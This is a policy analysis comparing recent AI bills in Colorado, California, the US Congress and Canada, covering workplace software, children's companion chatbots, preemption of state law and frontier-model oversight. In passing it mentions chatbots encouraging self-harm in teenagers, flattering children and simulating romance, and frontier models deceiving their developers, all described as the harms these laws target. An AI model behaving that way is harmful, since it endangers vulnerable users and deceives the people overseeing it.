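The case for Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, is that it gives people protections they can use. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports that Representative Jennifer Bacon, one of the sponsors, told a House committee that developers should explain their systems to the deployers responsible for using them correctly, more than to the attorney general. Under the 2024 law, companies would have kept impact assessments in files the public could not see, and completing the paperwork would have given them a legal presumption in their favor. Those assessments would not correct the record of someone refused a mortgage because of a debt that belongs to a person with the same name. Both the ACLU of Colorado and the state's Chamber of Commerce supported SB 26-189.

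The civil-rights reply is that discrimination by software usually shows up in totals, which no individual can see. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the software passes 200 of the men and 120 of the women. At the men's rate, 80 more women would have passed. Under the new law, all 880 rejected women can learn that software played a role, but none can tell whether she is one of the 80. If 5% of them ask for a human review, about four of those 44 women would be among the 80, so even a perfect reviewer would leave about 76 cases uncorrected. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for that gap every year, but now nobody is required to.

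The Colorado Privacy Act partly fills this gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it already requires many companies that profile people for such decisions to disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and to let people opt out of some of this profiling. But a company can meet the disclosure requirement by admitting that it has made no such evaluation.

The civil-rights groups have the stronger argument, mainly because the 2024 law contained both individual rights and paperwork, so legislators did not have to choose between them. Dropping the assessments did not lead to stronger individual rights, apart from the standard for human review and the ban on shifting liability by contract. It did lead to agreement on a law that companies are preparing to follow, whereas the old one had in effect been postponed twice and was being challenged in court. Dougherty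 said the new law "may be the best we can do right now".

Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative from Denver, voted for SB 26-189 because he thought some regulation was better than none. He has promised to introduce a bill with stronger protections in 2027, and he wants consumers to be able to sue.

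## Vetoed bills that returned: workplace AI and children's chatbots in California

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on software that manages workers, and AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots. In September 2026 he signed a successor to each. The workplace bill, SB 947, lost much of its content before it reached him. The chatbot bill, SB 1119, gave California far more detailed rules than it had before, though it may require less than the bill Newsom vetoed.

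Both successor bills came in the second year of the same two-year session, so all four bills faced the same governor and legislature. A change of personnel therefore can't explain why the two subjects diverged.

### SB 7 and its veto

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", in December 2024. Legislators amended it six times before passing it the following September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025). The bill would have required employers to notify workers and job applicants about their use of automated decision systems, and barred them from using customer ratings as the only or main data for decisions about someone's job.

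In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". A café that uses software to schedule shifts would presumably have had to send notices even if nobody had ever misused it. He also thought the restrictions were too broad. He wrote that customer ratings can help employers reward good staff, and that a law should address any unfair uses of them.

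### How SB 947 shrank

McNerney's second attempt is "significantly narrower" than SB 7, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on June 23. But only three of the six differences it lists are cuts. The new bill dropped the advance notices, the notices to job applicants and the ban on relying on customer ratings. The other three differences made it stricter, for example by barring employers from disciplining or firing anyone on the basis of a software result that a human reviewer had been unable to corroborate.

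The bill had become narrower a week earlier. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes the text of June 4, which still had the ban on relying on customer ratings that Newsom had singled out in his veto. That text also let workers sue and restricted the use of data about individual workers to set their pay. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 947 undid many of the amendments McNerney had accepted in SB 7. All three provisions were gone by June 16. McNerney may have restored them to trade them away, or he may have hoped to keep them.

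More cuts followed before the final votes. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces successive versions of the bill, so the June 4 text can be compared with the law.

| Part | SB 947 on June 4, 2026 | SB 947 as signed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Public and private employers, for their employees and independent contractors | The same employers, for their employees only | Narrower |
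| What they must do | Investigate independently before acting mainly on software; notify the worker; not predict behavior for job decisions; not base pay on personal data without justification | Have a human corroborate the software's result; notify the employee | Narrower |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely, but workers could get a copy of their data, the software's output and any impact assessment | Nobody routinely, but employees can get a description of their data | Narrower |
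| Who enforces, with what penalty | The Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, or workers who sue; $500 per violation | The Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors; $500 per violation | Mostly narrower |
| When it starts | No special date, so normally January 2027 | July 1, 2027 | Later |

The change from "worker" to "employee" matters most for people who find work through an app. The June text covered "deactivation", companies' term for cutting someone off from an app. One of the committee's examples was an Uber Eats driver who lost access after the company's facial recognition failed and later reached a settlement. The signed law would cover such a driver only if the driver legally counted as an employee. Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill. The drafters left the word "deactivation" in one enforcement clause, where it now has little to refer to.

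Legislators narrowed the ban on predicting workers' behavior, then deleted it in the final amendments. An early version prohibited any system that predicted, inferred or modified a worker's behavior, beliefs, personality or emotional state. By June 4, the ban applied only to systems that predicted or modified behavior, beliefs or intentions, and only if the employer meant to use the result for a job decision.

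The remaining rule bars employers from using software to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. The early version read "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action". The difference could matter for a product the privacy committee described, which scores groups of employees by how likely they are to unionize. Read literally, the signed law lets an employer calculate that score as long as it doesn't use the software to punish anyone for organizing.

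The rule on checking the software's result is also weaker. In June, a human reviewer had to investigate independently. Now a human has to "corroborate the decision", and may use the same data as the software. The privacy committee gave the example of cameras in delivery vans that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video would see the mistake, but one who only checked the camera's log of sudden stops would probably confirm the penalty, and the employer could argue that this was enough. The law now lists customer reviews, which SB 7 would have barred as the main basis for a decision, as an example of evidence that can support one.

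One late change helped employees by shifting the burden of proof. If the state shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. An earlier amendment had limited the duties to decisions based "primarily" on software, so without this shift an employer could say that the software was only one factor and leave the state to disprove it. But the change helps only if the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor brings a case, and the final text says that the commissioner "may" enforce the law, where earlier versions said "shall".

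The core of the bill survived. California employers may not discipline or fire an employee solely because of a software result, and they must give the employee written notice if software was the main basis for the decision. They also may not use these systems to infer protected traits, such as race or a medical condition, and may not retaliate against employees who assert their rights. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm, notes that the law applies to employers of any size and to software that is not marketed as AI.

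It is hard to say how many people this protects. The unions cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write résumés, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input, but a survey by a résumé company is weak evidence. The penalty may also be too small to change much. If each dismissal counts as one violation, an employer that let software fire 20 people would owe $10,000, although a court could award more in a civil case.

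Newsom's objections explain only some of the cuts. His message addressed the notices and the customer ratings, and its general complaint about broad restrictions might also apply to the ban on prediction. It did not mention independent contractors or the right to sue. Those changes look more like concessions to the bill's opponents. The June 23 analysis lists more than 50 of them, including growers, restaurants, hospitals, school administrators and counties, which presumably opposed the bill as employers.

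### The rest of the unions' package

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions pushed in 2026. CalMatters reported on September 30 that Newsom had signed seven of them. In the governor's announcement that day, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised four of the bills as the first of their kind in the country.

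Besides SB 947, these were SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and two surveillance bills. The *September 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from Wilson Turner Kosmo, an employment law firm, describes AB 1331 as restricting surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms and AB 1883 as restricting tools that collect neural data or recognize a worker's emotional state.

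The early text of SB 947 had also covered predictions about emotional state, so part of what McNerney gave up became law through AB 1883. The privacy committee also replaced a loose exemption for federal contractors in SB 947 with a narrower one from AB 1883, limited to aircraft, defense, space and national security. Comparing SB 7 only with SB 947 therefore slightly underestimates what the unions won.

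### Two chatbot bills in 2025

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition includes apps that offer an artificial friend or partner and can also include general products like ChatGPT.

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, was the milder of that year's two bills. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. TechNet says that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits after hearing from industry.

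AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, including encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations with a child. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces part of Newsom's veto message. He called such conversations "abhorrent" but feared that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

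Newsom had a point about the ban. A chatbot generates its answers from statistical patterns, so a developer can make a harmful answer rare but can hardly prove it impossible. Suppose a company simulates 100,000 conversations with a troubled teenager, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in three of them. The company would then know that its chatbot is capable of this, so AB 1064 would have barred it from offering the chatbot to minors. Supporters of the bill could reply that nobody should sell children a product with that defect.

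### What SB 1119 added to SB 243

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the 2026 bill, SB 1119. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, along with 12 other bills on children and the internet, including AB 1709, the social media law. The text is in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

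| Part | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators of companion chatbots, with extra duties toward users they know to be minors | The same operators, who must now determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children | Stronger |
| What they must do | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, have a procedure on suicide, remind minors to take breaks, limit sexual content | Also assess and reduce risks before release, limit children's time, provide parental controls and try to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior | Stronger |
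| Who checks | Nobody outside, though operators report yearly to a state suicide prevention office from July 2027 | An independent auditor every two years | Stronger |
| Who enforces, with what penalty | Injured users, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Public prosecutors, with penalties up to $15,000 per child; harmed children can also sue for their losses | Mixed |
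| When it starts | 2026 | Mostly July 2027, with audits due by 2029 | Later |

SB 243's duties toward minors depended on the operator knowing that a user was a minor, which gave operators a reason not to find out. SB 1119 closes this loophole by making operators use the age signals that another California law requires from phones and computers. An operator that can't or won't use them must treat every user as a child.

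By default, a child can use a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The chatbot does not send push notifications or use earlier conversations in new ones. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult or helping a child hide their chatbot use from parents.

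The audits assess whether an operator has followed the law, and the auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until January 2029, and operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Companies that specialize in companion chatbots are often much smaller, so the exemption may delay audits of some of the products that lawmakers were most concerned about.

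SB 243 already includes a right to sue, and the one in SB 1119 is narrower in some respects. Under SB 1119, a child has to show actual harm, which must exceed $1,000 if it is financial and amount to serious distress if it is emotional. The child can sue only over the duties that directly protect users, such as the time limits and the suicide procedure, and not over a missing risk assessment or audit. SB 243 guarantees an injured user at least $1,000 per violation, while SB 1119 has no minimum.

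Public enforcement is the larger gain. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million, or 50 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

SB 1119 may briefly weaken protection for children. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently in response to TechNet's complaint that the two laws would overlap. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it presumably takes effect on January 1, 2027, like most new California laws, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1. For those six months, operators would still need a suicide procedure for all users, but neither law would require them to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexual content from them.

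### Whether SB 1119 is weaker than the vetoed bill

AB 1064 and SB 1119 differ most in how safe a chatbot has to be before a company can offer it to children. AB 1064 would have ruled out any chatbot that could foreseeably cause the listed harms. Under SB 1119, the company in the earlier example has to reduce the risk of another harmful answer but can release the chatbot if its measures are reasonable.

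For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the bill contained a standard between the two. Amendments after the July 1 committee hearing required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. A court could have asked whether three harmful answers in 100,000 were too many, whatever precautions the company had taken. Later amendments removed the duty. It was the third ban on unreasonable risk to fail, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained one, and New York's chapter amendment removed another from the RAISE Act.

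The amendments also removed punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish a company, and the attorney general's yearly public report on the audits. The June version required annual audits, with the auditors' reports going straight to the attorney general. The final law requires audits every two years, an interval that Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill, had also suggested. The company sends the attorney general a summary, and the attorney general can ask for the full report "for cause".

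The rule on alerting parents also changed. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the signed text is less strict. When a threat is imminent, an operator can either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. It must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

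Other edits made the bill clearer or stricter. The June version prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning flattery designed to keep a child using the product. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called the term subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct. Children's advocates wanted a clear ban on simulated affection, like the one in a New York bill. The final text partly satisfied both groups by listing behaviors, including disproportionate praise, simulated romance and claims of a special relationship with the child.

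That list raises a free-speech problem because it restricts what a chatbot says. The committee's staff expected this objection and argued that the First Amendment does not protect a machine operating on its own. They relied partly on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. A court could still disagree and strike down parts of the list.

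Which bill is stronger depends partly on how companies would have responded to AB 1064. If it had driven every chatbot company to exclude minors, it would have prevented more harm than SB 1119 can, but teenagers would have lost whatever benefits they get from chatbots. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in late October 2025, shortly after the veto, so at least one company thought excluding minors was feasible. SB 1119 also lets companies exclude minors, and those that do mainly have to check ages and publish how they do it. But if companies had stayed in the market and fought AB 1064 in court, SB 1119's audits and time limits might well protect more children.

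### Why one subject gained and the other lost

The simplest explanation for the changes is that the sponsors followed Newsom's instructions. He had asked for a narrower workplace bill and a chatbot bill that built on SB 243, and he got both. This explains the chatbot bill well but the workplace bill less well, because McNerney kept the ban on relying on customer ratings until June, and legislators continued to cut the bill after they had met the specific objections in the veto message.

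Public alarm about chatbots had also grown. The committee's analysis lists several deaths of teenagers and young adults that families blame on chatbots, including a 13-year-old in Colorado and a 17-year-old in Georgia. But Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit came before the vetoes, and Newsom already called the conversations abhorrent in his veto message. After the vetoes, more lawsuits followed in November 2025, and 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies in December. These events probably made a second bill harder to veto, but they don't show that Newsom would have signed AB 1064 if it had come back unchanged.

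The ballot measure explains more of what SB 1119 contained. After the veto, AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a measure on chatbots that covered age checks, risk assessments, privacy and audits. Other advocacy groups objected to OpenAI's role in writing its own rules, and Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework for the bill.

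What happened to the audits is the best evidence that this mattered. TechNet opposed them in both years. They were removed from SB 243 in 2025 but stayed in SB 1119 in 2026, after OpenAI, which makes the most widely used chatbot, had accepted audits in its own proposal. OpenAI later supported the bill. Legislators also had a reason to act before voters did, because in California they generally can't change a law passed by ballot measure without voters' approval. But the campaign had stopped by July, two months before the bill passed, so the threat of a ballot measure alone can't explain why Newsom signed it.

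Newsom's ambitions, a popular explanation, might explain why he was willing to sign something for the unions in his last year in office, but not why SB 947 became so much weaker before it reached him. Many people expect him to run for president after his term ends, and both children's safety and union support would help. But he was already a likely candidate when he vetoed both bills in 2025.

Federal policy favored the chatbot bill, but that probably had little to do with Newsom's decision on either bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a proposal to override state AI laws, with an exclusion for child safety but not for workplace rules. Fear of a federal response would therefore have given Newsom reason to veto SB 947 again, but he signed it with a statement mocking the White House.

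The number of opponents fits the results best. Committee analyses from June and July listed eight organizations against SB 1119, nearly all of which would have accepted it with changes, and more than 50 against SB 947. The Senate had passed SB 1119 by 39–0 and SB 947 by 29–9. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018, the broader bill on automated decisions, had more than 70 opponents, lost its testing requirements and died in the same weeks. SB 1119, like the frontier-model laws, regulates a few companies in one industry, while SB 947 affects almost every employer in California.

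Three bills are too few to prove the point, and the number of opponents partly depends on what is in a bill. McNerney could have reduced opposition by exempting small businesses or public agencies, but kept both covered and dropped contractors and the right to sue instead. Union support probably explains why SB 947 passed when AB 1018 did not. It would help to know who asked for each cut, but there is no public record of this.

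## AI bills in Congress and other national parliaments

A state legislator whose bill fails can often reintroduce it within a year. In Congress the wait can be two years, and a second attempt is usually followed by another. The main exception to the usual pattern for AI bills is a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which failed in 2025 and returned four times in eighteen months with different terms.

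### Why federal bills keep coming back

A Congress lasts two years, and every unfinished bill lapses when it ends. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. The previous Congress enacted 274 laws from more than 15,000 bills, so a member who cares about a subject usually has to reintroduce their bill. This takes little work, because the member can file the old text under a new number and ask the same colleagues to cosponsor it.

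In the House, leaders of the majority party decide which bills get a floor vote. On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the floor.

The Senate also requires 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Republicans hold 53 seats, so an AI bill needs at least seven votes from outside the party. Having a sponsor from each party helps but does not guarantee a floor vote. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A modest bipartisan bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud had not moved past introduction by February (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

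Sponsors of AI bills try to attach their text to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense act. They can also use budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019 and again in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The bill is the federal counterpart of the state bills on automated decisions, and all versions would have left state law in place.

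The 2019 bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to write rules requiring impact assessments for "high-risk" automated systems. It covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, companies holding data on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers. Companies could choose whether to publish their assessments, so a firm that found its hiring software rejected too many women would not have had to make that finding public.

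The sponsors largely rewrote the bill for 2022. The new text applied to "critical decisions" in listed areas, including jobs, housing, credit, health care and education, which made its coverage easier to predict. It also covered much smaller companies, with revenue above $5 million, if they built systems for larger ones to use in those decisions. Companies would have had to send the FTC an annual summary report. The FTC would have put some of the information in a public database and hired 75 people to do the work. The 2023 and 2025 bills kept this structure.

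In the five-part comparison, the second federal attempt strengthened companies' duties and the oversight of them, and mostly widened who is covered. Colorado's law on the same subject lost its assessment requirements over a similar period. The difference probably has to do with how close each text was to taking effect. The 2019, 2022 and 2023 federal bills all lapsed without a committee vote, so their sponsors never had to make concessions to get one and could improve the drafting as they liked. Opponents had little reason to bargain over a bill they expected to fail.

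### Preemption, the proposal that kept failing

Narrowing a bill to preempt state AI laws leaves more state protections in place, whereas narrowing a safety bill reduces protections. Unlike the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a preemption bill also raises the question of what Congress would put in place of the state rules.

In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a budget reconciliation bill containing the first version of the moratorium, which would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This version offered nothing in return. Its supporters had no need to offer safety duties, because reconciliation allowed the Senate to pass the bill without any Democratic votes.

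But because the Byrd rule applied, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision so that states wanting money from a federal broadband program would have to comply with the moratorium, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June 2025. Late that month, the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn dropped the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

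Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and preemption still had enough support that Republican leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill in December 2025. They dropped the idea.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot override state law by order, so he used it to pressure states. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. It also directed advisers to write recommendations for Congress. In March 2026, they recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them protect children and decide how their own agencies use AI. They advised against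 creating a new federal rulemaking body and proposed no testing or reporting duties for frontier developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer of safety duties on June 4, 2026, when they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that this provision had already brought Trahan significant pushback.

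| Proposal | State laws overridden | For how long | Safety duties offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | The same, with conditional exemptions, in states that take certain broadband money | Five years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection |
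| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits and incident reports | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders to stop a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Outside evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |

The Senate's 60-vote threshold explains much of this. Outside reconciliation, preemption needs Democratic votes, and Democrats wanted federal rules in exchange. Events also changed the terms of that exchange. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Before then, administration officials had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and focused on overriding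 state safety laws.

### What the June draft offered

The safety provisions of the June draft resembled California's SB 53 but added an auditor. According to *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

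Each large developer would also have had to hire an independent verification organization, an outside auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to check whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. Illinois, which enacted the first audit requirement of this kind, lets the company write the document that the auditor checks. The adequacy check would have filled that gap, but the draft would also have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, weakening their incentive to be careful.

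Some federal definitions were broader than those in state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a catastrophe did not have to happen in a single incident, and that a company had to report some events before anyone was hurt. But the reporting duty did not cover models that deceive their developers, which the state laws do cover.

The draft would exempt general laws, common-law lawsuits, and rules on the use or deployment of AI. Rules on deployment are hard to separate from rules on development. If a state requires a company to test a chatbot before offering it to children, the rule concerns deployment, but the company may have to change how it trains the model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could apply to all three state laws on frontier developers.

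Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. That judgment depends partly on a guess about what states would have done during the three years of preemption. The loss would be modest if they would only have copied Illinois, since the federal draft also contained audits, but it could be large if they would have gone on to ban unreasonably dangerous models.

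The rest of the draft included proposals for scholarships, grants to open-source maintainers, research programs and notices about layoffs caused by AI. DLA Piper found text from several bipartisan bills in the draft, including a long-standing measure to make CAISI permanent by law. Sponsors combine bills to gather votes, although a long text also gives more people something to oppose.

### The narrower bargain of July

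Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, with four cosponsors, two from each party. It dropped the education, workforce, fraud and research sections and changed the terms for overriding state law. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an override limited to the subjects the bill itself regulates, which are disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

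The wording leaves unclear whether the clause would override state laws already in force. According to the summary, the clause would forbid states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which might leave existing duties alone, but it is also aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, reads it as overriding new state laws. A company that wants to avoid its Illinois audit could argue that it overrides existing laws too.

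Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had objected to the June preemption but now supported the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would let states keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. This is unusually good evidence of cause, because the group named its objection, the sponsors changed that provision, and the group then changed its position.

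The safety provisions moved in both directions:

| Part | June draft | July bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Heavy duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; the heaviest above $5 billion and $10 billion | Mixed |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, report incidents including deception by a model | Mostly stronger |
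| Who checks | Licensed auditor tests compliance and adequacy at every large developer | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed body assesses adequacy at the very largest only | Narrower |
| Who enforces, with what penalty | Federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day | The same, with up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Stronger |

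The spending test covers some companies that the state laws miss because they spend heavily on AI but have little revenue. A company with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would have to meet the state-style duties under the July bill but not under SB 53. The loss of the whistleblower section matters more than its length suggests, because an auditor can learn only from the company's records and staff.

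The new emergency power is the largest addition. If an assessor concludes, for example, that a model is about to help criminals attack hospital networks on a scale that could kill more than 50 people, the assessor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

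No state law on frontier models contains such a power, so this one is a gain. But it applies only to imminent catastrophes, and the bill would make it the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on that ground. For less urgent risks, the bill uses a softer test, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects to cure diseases could claim enormous benefits and so pass the test with a fairly dangerous model.

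Supporters saw relying on outside assessors as a way to keep up with the technology. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," said Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. That is a fair point about technical standards, but the approach depends heavily on a market of assessors that barely exists. The bill would have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI companies.

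### The proposals of late 2026

By December, the main frontier bills no longer overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

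| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
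| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Status in early December | Summary published November 19, with text to follow | Introduced by Schiff | Discussion draft published December 2 |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated for licensing around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023, before governments turned toward investment and adoption. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it may change less than the word "licensing" suggests.

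The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had found that state bills were moving from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047, so the federal draft revives a provision that states had been giving up.

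The bill's weakness is its start date. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Strong duties that start in the middle of 2028 would do nothing about models released before then.

Dropping preemption can lose a bill political support. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set safeguards. Her support suggests that some Republicans now value state authority over a single national rule, but one member's support is far short of the votes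 needed in the Senate.

None of these proposals had become law by December 4. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it still contains the preemption clause that Trahan has since abandoned. The full text of the revised FRONTIER Act was to come later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI proposal called their text a discussion draft in a release carried by the same service.

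Any of these bills that has not passed by January 3 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will have the majority. Democrats could then schedule hearings and votes, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so part of what the bills would require may happen without a law. A later president could withdraw that instruction far more easily than get a law repealed.

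### Canada: a government bill that ran out of time

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was one of three parts of Bill C-27, which the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced in June 2022. The other two parts would have rewritten privacy law. An earlier privacy bill had lapsed at the 2021 election. The AI part would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The maximum fine for the worst offenses would have been C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

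The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics said that nobody could judge a law whose scope was unknown. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models. These amendments would have made the stalled bill more specific and, in places, stricter.

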